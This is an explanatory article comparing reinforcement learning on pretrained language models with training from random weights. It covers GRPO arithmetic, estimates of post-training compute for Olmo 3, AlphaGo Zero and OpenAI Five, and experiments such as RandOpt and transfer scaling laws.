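# Reinforcement learning on pretrained models versus training from random weights, and what post-training compute shows

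## How a model is pretrained and then trained further, and how the compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers start with a network full of random numbers, train it on trillions of words until its predictions are good, and then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems. A growing part of that later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program changes the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL can in principle start from random numbers too, and has in some games, but developers almost never do this with language models. How much RL adds to the network it starts from depends a good deal on what one counts.

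### From random weights to a finished model

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside it, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them. The weights start out random, so the untrained network outputs noise. In pretraining, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this trillions of times produces a base model.

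A base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush's name, moved on to the governor of Florida, and then produced scraps of web text that ended with the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further from the same base model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

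The Allen Institute for AI published the full training sequence for one family of models, including the data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens. They then ran "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, twice in parallel, and merged the results. Finally, they trained the model on another 100 billion tokens with long documents. All three stages use next-token prediction, and they call the result the base model.

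Midtraining is a form of continued pretraining, in which an existing model gets more next-token training, usually on specialised text. This training alone can improve a model substantially. In one experiment in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), 150 billion tokens of mathematical text raised a small model's score on grade-school word problems from 2.9 to 20.5 per cent.

Post-training starts from the base model. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the team used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference tuning, then RL. SFT still trains the model to predict the next token, but on worked examples of the output the developer wants, typically with the loss computed on the answer and not on the question. Preference tuning trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The team also released a variant called RL-Zero that went straight from the base model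 to RL. The "zero" refers to the missing SFT, and the weights had already been trained on all 5.5 trillion tokens and more.

### One step of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it is simple enough to follow by hand. The program draws a batch of prompts, say mathematics problems. For each prompt the current model writes a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts, with enough randomness in the choice of tokens that the attempts differ. A grader gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The program then computes an "advantage" for each rollout by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

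$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Finally, it changes the weights to make every token more likely in rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely in rollouts with a negative one. The changed model then generates the next batch of rollouts. Batches are large. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems, or 768 rollouts per update.

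Take a group of eight rollouts in which two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success stands 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is 0.433, and after the division the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58. Each success therefore pushes three times as hard as each failure. Had seven of the eight succeeded, the lone failure would have pushed hardest. (Some recipes skip the division. Khatri and colleagues tried three versions and found that they performed about equally well.)

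If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the group contributes nothing to the update, although generating it took as much compute as generating any other. A group of eight successes also contributes nothing. Developers commonly discard such groups before the update, as in *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of training on long multi-turn tasks.

This is the practical reason for starting from pretrained weights. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, a group of eight tries contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. That is 90 per cent when $p$ is a quarter and under 8 per cent when $p$ is one in a hundred. For random weights, $p$ is far smaller. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess with a vocabulary of 81 tokens and four tokens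 per move. A network that picked tokens at random would find a particular move about once in 43 million tries. A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, and its answers can be thousands of tokens long. Shen and colleagues conclude that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models.

Researchers use two scores to judge what RL has done. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves on one try, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k tries. The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, which a model solves with probability 0.5 and 0.05. Its pass@1 is 27.5 per cent, and its pass@64 is about 98 per cent because it will almost always solve both problems in 64 tries. If RL changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@64 falls to 50 per cent. Measuring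 pass@k well takes many samples; *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) draws 256 per problem.

### Where the training data comes from

In pretraining and SFT, all the text exists before the run begins. RL needs only tasks and a way to grade them, and the model generates the rest of the text during the run. *DeepSeekMath* is an extreme case because the scores were the only new information in its RL stage. That stage used about 144,000 questions, all of which had already appeared in the SFT data, and sampled 64 solutions to each, or about nine million solutions in one pass over the questions.

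Having the model write its solutions only once, at the start, would save compute, but those solutions work less well than fresh ones later in training. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two approaches using a simpler method, which trains only on correct solutions. Solutions from the starting model worked as well as fresh ones early on, but fresh ones worked clearly better once the model had changed through training. The model therefore has to keep writing solutions throughout the run, and this uses most of the compute.

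Tasks have also become longer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median was two minutes and one turn for instruction following, compared with 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. A software engineering task also needs an environment, a working computer set-up in which the model can edit files and run programs. When no program can check the answer, developers use another language model as the grader, and that model has to be run too.

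### The arithmetic of compute

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. When a network with $N$ parameters processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is about $2N$. Working out how each weight should change adds about $4N$. In models that send each token through only part of the network, $N$ counts just the parameters that are active for that token. The usual estimates follow:

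- Pretraining, continued pretraining and SFT cost about $6N$ per token.
- RL costs about $2N$ per generated token plus about $6N$ per token trained on, plus the grader.

If the model trains once on everything it generates, RL takes $8N$ FLOPs per token. Many recipes also keep a frozen reference copy of the model and penalise the new weights for drifting too far from it. Running that copy adds $2N$, which gives Shen and colleagues' figure of $10N$. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also uses $10N$ but doesn't count the grading model's compute, so even a careful FLOP figure may omit some of the compute used.

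The base model of Olmo 3 32B was trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, counting both midtraining runs, so its training compute was 6 × 32 billion × 5.8 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens in the RL stage of the Think version. At $8N$ FLOP per token, that is 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The added-compute ratio is the compute a developer uses after the base model is finished, divided by the compute used to train the base model. For the RL stage alone, the ratio here is 0.43 per cent.

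That figure assumes that the model generated only as many tokens as it trained on, but it may well have generated more. In *Divergent Paths*, generation took 89 per cent of the FLOP. By the formula, that share implies that the model processed or generated about 24 tokens for each one it trained on, partly because groups with identical rewards were discarded. The same ratio would raise the Olmo figure to nearly 3 per cent.

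### Why FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars disagree

Morrison and colleagues also measured how long the graphics processors (GPUs) ran at each stage and how much energy they drew. Set beside the FLOP estimates, their measurements give quite different ratios for the same model:

| Olmo 3 32B Think, relative to its base model | FLOP (estimated) | GPU-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
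| RL | 0.4% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| All added training | 1.2% | 10.4% | 8.3% |

SFT used more FLOP than RL, but RL took more than five times as many GPU-hours as SFT. The FLOP column leaves out preference tuning, which took only 661 GPU-hours.

The gap arises because RL uses the hardware inefficiently. In pretraining, the network processes long stretches of text in parallel. When generating rollouts for RL, it produces one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Rollouts for Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts to finish. These GPUs were H100s, which can each perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Based on the figures above, the base-model stages used about 28 per cent of that capacity and RL about 1.4 per cent. Energy falls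 in between because an idle GPU draws less power.

Dollars bring in prices. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, convert FLOP to money like this:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

If every GPU-hour costs the same, the dollar ratio equals the GPU-hour ratio. The two differ when a developer uses different chips for different stages or pays for a grader by the call. Utilisation is the uncertain term. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and SFT. For RL, they give 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. The Olmo estimate is near the bottom of the appendix range.

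So a ratio given without a unit can mislead by a factor of twenty. Khatri and colleagues put RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75 per cent of pretraining, but that figure is based on GPU-hours, and the share of FLOP was probably smaller.

### Final runs and the research behind them

All these ratios cover only the runs that produced the released weights, and leave out trial runs, failures, and models that the developer never ships. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP would probably be larger, because experiments tend to use hardware less efficiently.

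Morrison and colleagues measured GPU-hours directly and got a similar result, with development taking 82 per cent of the hours behind Olmo 3. Its share was highest in the later stages, at over 90 per cent of the hours for RL compared with 68.5 per cent for pretraining. Including development therefore raises the added-compute ratio. Across both sizes of Olmo 3, the final RL runs took 8.5 per cent as many GPU-hours as the final base-model runs, but the figure is about 22 per cent when development is included on both sides.

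Lambert's talk includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute is divided. The share for post-training and RL rises from 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67 per cent to 7. The later quarters are projections. These company-wide figures don't give the added-compute ratio for any single model, because they mix experiments with final runs and because several releases may start from the same base model.

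### Words that give a position and no amount

"Fine-tuning", "post-training" and "further training" all mean that training started from an already trained checkpoint, but they don't indicate how much training followed. For example, Olmo 3 32B has two post-trained versions that share a base, and the stages specific to the Think version used 17 times as much energy as those specific to the version that answers directly. The amount varies far more between companies. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, puts its own training at 75 and 85 per cent of the total compute for its Composer models, which gives added-compute ratios of 3 and about 5.7.

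"Post-training" has also changed its meaning. Lambert traces the term to OpenAI and its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023, where it covered the training that made the model more factual and better behaved. *BERT Post-Training for Review Reading Comprehension and Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis* (2019) had already used the term, mainly for further training of BERT, an early Google language model, on laptop and restaurant reviews. Most of that training would now count as continued pretraining. *GRACE* (2020) used both "post-training" and "pretraining" for a single run of this kind, which took more than five days on eight GPUs.

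The boundary between pretraining and post-training is still not settled. Lambert's book counts midtraining as post-training, whereas Ettinger and colleagues count it as part of making the base model. Counting Olmo 3 32B's midtraining as post-training raises the model's added-compute ratio in GPU-hours from 10.4 to 13.4 per cent.

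## AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five: reinforcement learning from random weights in games

RL from random weights has had its clearest successes in games. Go is the most useful case because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a program that started from human games and then one that didn't.

### AlphaGo and its human start

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every continuation. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, recounts that researchers also failed to write down good rules of thumb for the game. The remaining options were to learn from game records or from self-play.

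AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the expert's next move. It predicted 57.0 per cent of moves correctly in games held back from training, against 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program. They then copied its weights into a second network, which they trained by reinforcement learning. The second network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original network.

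This is the same order of training as in a language model, with next-move prediction in place of next-token prediction. The team's reason was also similar. Human moves give immediate feedback on every position, whereas a self-play game gives one result at the end.

The full program combined its networks with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. The search worked better with the network that imitated humans than with the stronger RL network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans spread their choices over several promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. The same narrowing can lower a language model's pass@k. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

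### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind trained a new Go program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It started from random weights and learned only by playing itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argued that expert data is often expensive or unavailable, and that even good expert data may limit how strong a system can become.

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of who will win, from −1 to +1. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position once, and the program averages the estimate into the score of every move along the line. In choosing a line, the program favours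 moves with a high average score, and also moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried.

At the end, the program counts how often the search visited each move. These shares, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, are usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities, and the program picks its move from them. When the game is over, the rules give the result $z$, which is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

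$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the network to predict the winner, the second trains it to match the search's choice of moves, and the third keeps the weights small. The network learns to produce in one step something close to what took the search 1,600 simulations, and the improved network then makes the next search stronger. At the start the network's estimates are noise, but learning can begin because the rules still score every finished game correctly.

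The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, or about 19 a second. After three hours the program was capturing stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals hadn't known. It was surprisingly slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn early.

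A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games. The resulting program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Master, an unpublished version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, was rated 4,858. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11.

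### What the comparisons isolate

These scores also reflect differences other than the starting weights. AlphaGo Lee, for example, had an older network design. When the team trained the old and new designs on the same self-play games, the new one rated about 1,200 Elo points higher, so a good part of the 100–0 result probably came from the design.

AlphaGo Master is a closer match to AlphaGo Zero. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search, but its training started from human data. It also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and quick simulated games to judge positions, and either could have made it weaker.

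To compare RL with learning from human data, the team also trained a network of the AlphaGo Zero design to predict human moves, and it reached 60.4 per cent accuracy. This network was the stronger player at first, and it stayed better at predicting both the moves and the results of professional games. The self-taught player still beat it within the first 24 hours of training, so RL alone can beat imitation alone in Go. However, the human-trained network had no RL afterwards, so we can't tell from this test whether RL works better from human-trained weights or from random ones, which is the comparison that matters for language models.

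The method also worked in other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network from random weights for each. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo in under two. In 100-game matches, the fully trained versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses.

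AlphaZero's training took few hours because it used so much hardware. It ran on 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and only 64, of a newer type, to update the network. RL for language models also uses most of its hardware to generate attempts.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each team sees only part of the map, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the game by self-play. It played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, and it made about 20,000 decisions per game.

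The project ran into a problem that DeepMind didn't have with Go, because the game and the software kept changing. The publisher released new versions of Dota 2, and the team kept adding inputs, actions and network layers. Starting again each time would have been too expensive, so the team developed a set of methods it called "surgery" for carrying the weights over. In the simplest case, the new network $\hat{\pi}$ has to give every action the same probability as the old network $\pi$ for any observation $o$:

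$$\forall o \quad \hat{\pi}_{\hat{\theta}}(o) = \pi_{\theta}(o)$$

If the OpenAI Five team added a new input with its connection weights set to zero, the network behaved exactly as before until training changed those weights. The team made more than twenty such changes to the network in ten months.

After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final versions of the game, network and training settings throughout.

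| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Carried through more than 20 changes | Random at the start, no changes |
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Duration | 10 months | 2 months |
| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0; won 99.4% of 7,257 public games | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI Five therefore took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, some 14 times the lower estimate for the RL stage of Olmo 3 32B Think, although its network had only about 159 million parameters, a two-hundredth as many. (The duration of Rerun is less certain than the table suggests. Berner and colleagues put it at two months but also give start and end dates less than four weeks apart.)

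Inheriting weights saved time and compute during development. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty fresh runs, each as long as Rerun, would have taken 40 months instead of 10. At Rerun's compute per run, those twenty runs would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI Five used about as much compute as five Reruns, so surgery saved compute if the alternative was more than about five fresh runs. With surgery, the team also always had a strong agent on which to test the next change. The team moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the championship match, which left no time for a fresh run.

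But the inherited weights led to a weaker player. OpenAI Five levelled off, while Rerun overtook it and was still improving when the team stopped. Berner and colleagues don't establish why. It may be that surgery, which is designed to preserve old behaviour, also keeps habits that suited an earlier version of the game or earlier settings, and later training then has to undo those habits. OpenAI Five did keep many features of its early style of play, such as relying heavily on large group fights, but nobody showed that these held it back.

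Rerun used about 20 per cent of OpenAI Five's compute, but it depended on settings that the team had worked out during the first ten months. Its compute figure leaves out the research that made the run possible, as do the figures for the final runs of language models.

### What a game supplies

A game program can give the network a list of legal moves, about 35 in a typical chess position. A network that had to write its moves as text would have far more options, such as the 43 million four-token sequences in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments. But reinforcement learning from random weights can work without a short list. OpenAI Five chose from 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step, which is comparable to the size of a language model's vocabulary.

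Games also have exact scoring. AlphaGo Zero used a version of the Go rules that lets a program score any final position. The usual human scoring rules don't work if players stop before settling who controls each area, and a network with random weights would often stop that early.

In Dota 2, a single result after 20,000 decisions gives little information about which decisions were good. The team therefore added smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources, and found that these were important for successful training. OpenAI Five learned without human game records, but the team chose the rewards from their own knowledge of the game and used hand-written rules to decide which items to buy.

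A suitable opponent may be the most important thing a game offers. In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the player, so each side wins about half the time, even if both play at random. At those odds, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts would be all successes or all failures, which is close to ideal for learning. The difficulty of a mathematics problem, by contrast, doesn't adjust to the ability of the model attempting it.

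Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods can solve any zero-sum game between two teams if developers can run hundreds of thousands of copies in parallel. These conditions cover many games, but not answering questions or writing software.

### A language model with random weights

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and a question has one correct answer that is five tokens long. Random weights give every token roughly the same probability, so the chance of producing the answer is

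$$\left(\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^5 \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-24}$$

or about 3 in 10²⁴. In practice every rollout fails, every advantage is zero, and the weights never change.

More compute wouldn't help. A small model with a billion parameters needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate five tokens, and the first success would take 3 × 10²³ attempts on average. That comes to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, nearly three billion times the compute used to train the base model of Olmo 3 32B. Even if a million different answers counted as correct, each attempt would have only about a 3 in 10¹⁸ chance of success.

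Pretraining avoids the problem because the text supplies the right token at every position, so the model never has to guess it first. The text also supplies the correct earlier tokens, so the model can learn the fifth token of an answer before it can produce the first four. Even a learner that could only guess would find a five-token answer within 250,000 guesses if it were told after each token whether it was right, because it would need at most 50,000 guesses per token.

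To reward partial progress, as the Dota team did, developers would need a grader that could tell which of two strings of random tokens was slightly closer to a good answer. It's hard to see how a grader could do that without a model of language.

### The argument for learning from experience

Some researchers think the field has come to rely too heavily on human data. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on RL, make the best-known version of this argument. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitating people has produced very general systems, but argue that imitation alone probably can't take AI beyond human ability in many important fields. New theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data, and most of the human data that could improve a strong system has been used up or soon will be.

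Silver and Sutton therefore want systems to produce their own data by acting and observing what happens, so that the data improves as the systems do. These systems would learn continuously over months or years, and their rewards would come from measurable results in the world, such as exam scores or the strength of a new material. A system that learns from human ratings can't discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. Systems that learn from their own experience might also learn to reason in ways that don't resemble human thought. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago would have approached physics in Newton's terms, and that physicists needed experiments to get further.

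The obvious reply is that a system needs some prior knowledge before it can have useful experiences, and Silver and Sutton provide much of the evidence. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It generated a hundred million formal proofs through RL, but only after training on about a hundred thousand that people had written. They also acknowledge that human data reduced the need for exploration, and that the RL systems that mastered games never moved from simulations to open-ended problems.

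They object to relying on imitation alone and expect future systems to build on "today's strong foundations", so a developer could accept nearly all of their argument and still start from a base model. The calculation above is a problem only for those who want to train from random weights.

### Attempts in 2026

Silver now appears to want exactly that. He left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a new company in London. Its press release, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, carried by Morningstar, describes a "superlearner" that would acquire knowledge and skills "without relying on human data". Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, describe its approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation."

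Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and calls it Europe's largest seed investment ever. Sovereign AI, a British government fund, also invested (Sovereign AI, 2026). NVIDIA has assigned engineers to work with the company on hardware and software for large-scale RL, and in June Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

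By September the company had also hired six people as cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which was trained partly on records of human games and played the video game StarCraft II at the highest level. The announcements so far cover money, staff and computing, but no trained system.

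## Experiments that compare pretrained with random starting weights

Developers start from pretrained weights because, after enough pretraining, weights that do a new task well seem to lie close by. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested this by changing a model's weights at random and checking whether it got better at a task. A large pretrained model often did, but the same method failed to improve a network that had no pretraining.

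### Guessing weights at random

The method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 copies of a model and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy. It scores every copy on 200 training problems from one task, such as Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. RandOpt keeps the best 50 copies, has each answer every new question, and takes the most common answer. It doesn't update any copy's weights based on that copy's mistakes or on the other copies.

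To measure how often a guess helps, Gan and Isola define a "solution density". If $s(\theta)$ is the score of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\epsilon$ is random noise of size $\sigma$, the density is the probability that the noise raises the score by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\,s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\,\right]$$

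Across Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the estimated share of changed copies that at least matched the original rose with model size, from 0 to 64 per cent on grade-school word problems and from 8 to 60 per cent on Countdown. The share that gained at least 5 per cent also rose with size, so the trend probably isn't only due to larger models tolerating noise better. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

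The effect requires pretraining. With random starting weights, RandOpt scored near zero on Countdown at every model size. It also failed to improve GPT-2, an early language model with 0.1 billion parameters. Large gains began only at about 1.5 billion parameters. Gan and Isola write in their ICML abstract that good weights are also rare around "insufficiently trained" models.

A toy experiment suggests that the variety of the pretraining data matters too. When Gan and Isola pretrained a small network to continue several kinds of curves, random changes to its weights produced many different plausible continuations. Random changes to an untrained network's weights had almost no effect. A network pretrained only on straight lines already continued lines almost perfectly, so random changes could not improve it.

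### RandOpt and reinforcement learning

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with GRPO and with PPO, an older RL method that trains a second network to estimate future rewards. They set the training compute to be about equal. These are the results for Olmo 3 7B Instruct:

| Accuracy (%) | Before | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
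| Short Python programs | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |

The comparison favours RandOpt because it takes a vote among 50 models, while the RL models answer once. When a vote over 50 answers was also used for the RL models, they reached about 79 per cent on Countdown. RL outperformed RandOpt on Python when training started from the Olmo 3 7B base model, with GRPO scoring 58.5 per cent and RandOpt 40.5.

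The runs were also short. RandOpt generates a million training answers of at most 1,024 tokens each, which takes at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model. That is about 1/300 of the lower estimate for the RL stage of Olmo 3 32B Think. So random guessing can match a small amount of RL, but its gains were already levelling off as more guesses were added. Gan and Isola leave open whether it could teach a model dramatically new skills.

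Some of the gain was also superficial. RandOpt raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on the word problems by 19.0 percentage points through putting correct answers in the required format and by 12.3 points through getting more answers right. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

### Are the good weights really nearby?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that they don't depend on changing the weights. They left the weights unchanged and gave each "copy" a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, then selected and voted as before. On Countdown this raised Olmo 3 7B Instruct from 66.6 to 90.7 per cent, compared with 91.7 for RandOpt. A plain majority vote over ordinary samples from the unchanged model did as well, at 92.1 per cent, though Gan and Isola had reported only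 66.8 for a vote of this kind. The selection step still mattered with weaker models.

As Dufour and colleagues say, these results don't rule out good weights nearby, but they make RandOpt's scores weak evidence for such weights. The scores are still evidence for the value of pretraining, because a majority vote can only help if the model already gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and a network with random weights doesn't.

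In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give better evidence that the necessary change is small. They froze each model and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which is added to the layer's output. These numbers are the same for every input, so only the frozen model can distinguish one question from another. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the method raised mean accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small add-on to the weights, reached 74.5 per cent with roughly a hundred times as many trained numbers.

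Rules that pretraining couldn't have taught were a partial exception. Gröger and colleagues split LoRA's effect into a part common to all inputs and a part that varied between inputs. The common part kept 92 per cent of the gain for rules the model could already follow, such as copying the input, but 74 per cent for made-up rules, such as an arbitrary letter cipher. All this training used labelled answers, so it doesn't show that a long RL run makes an equally simple change.

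### The same network from both starts

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, compared pretrained and random starting weights using supervised training rather than RL. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, to forecast time series (sequences of measurements), and trained an identical network from random weights on the same data. Each network received 512 values, converted to tokens, and predicted what came next.

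After 128 training steps with all weights trained, the pretrained network's error on the next value was 49.51, against 151.8 for the random start. The error measure, CRPS, compares the whole range of predicted outcomes with what happened, and lower is better. When LoRA was applied to the attention layers instead, the errors were 20.10 and 154.5. The comparison with all weights trained is fairer, because LoRA leaves most of the random network's weights frozen at their random values. Neither network was yet much use for forecasting, since ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had an error of 11.94.

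The models that started from random weights needed roughly three times as much training, but by step 4,096 their error was similar to that of the pretrained models. Roger and colleagues say in their main text that the pretrained models end with lower error, but in their appendix they describe the final levels as similar and conclude that pretraining speeds up learning without changing the final error.

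They also found a likely reason for the head start. For each example, training computes a direction in which to change the weights. In the pretrained network, these directions were similar across different time series from the first step, so the examples reinforced one another. In the random network, the directions were almost unrelated until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the error began to fall only then.

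This evidence comes from one small model and one collection of data, and Roger and colleagues note that earlier studies of language models in forecasting disagree. Some found little benefit from pretraining, while others found large gains when data was scarce or came from a new domain. *Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for faster learning on a related task. Its models learned to predict how much memory or time a program would use, and training converged faster when part of the network was pretrained.

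The random network could catch up because forecasting, unlike RL, gives it a correct value to learn from in every example.

### Measuring the benefit in data

Researchers had already tried to put a number on what pretraining is worth. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), a team at OpenAI pretrained networks on English text and then trained them on Python code. They asked how much extra Python a network of the same size would need to do equally well from random weights. They called this amount the "effective data transferred", $D_T$, and found that a simple formula fitted it well when Python was scarce:

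$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, in characters, and $N$ is the number of parameters. For English to Python, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. Take a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times (3 \times 10^5)^{0.18} \times (4 \times 10^7)^{0.38} \approx 1.4 \times 10^8$$

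Pretraining on English was therefore equivalent to about 140 million characters of Python, or 475 times as much Python as the network was given. The formula is only approximate, and the team's measured curves give a multiple nearer 1,000. According to the formula, a model ten times larger would make the benefit, $D_T$, 2.4 times as large. Ten times as much Python would make $D_T$ only 1.5 times as large, so the multiple would fall from 475 to about 72.

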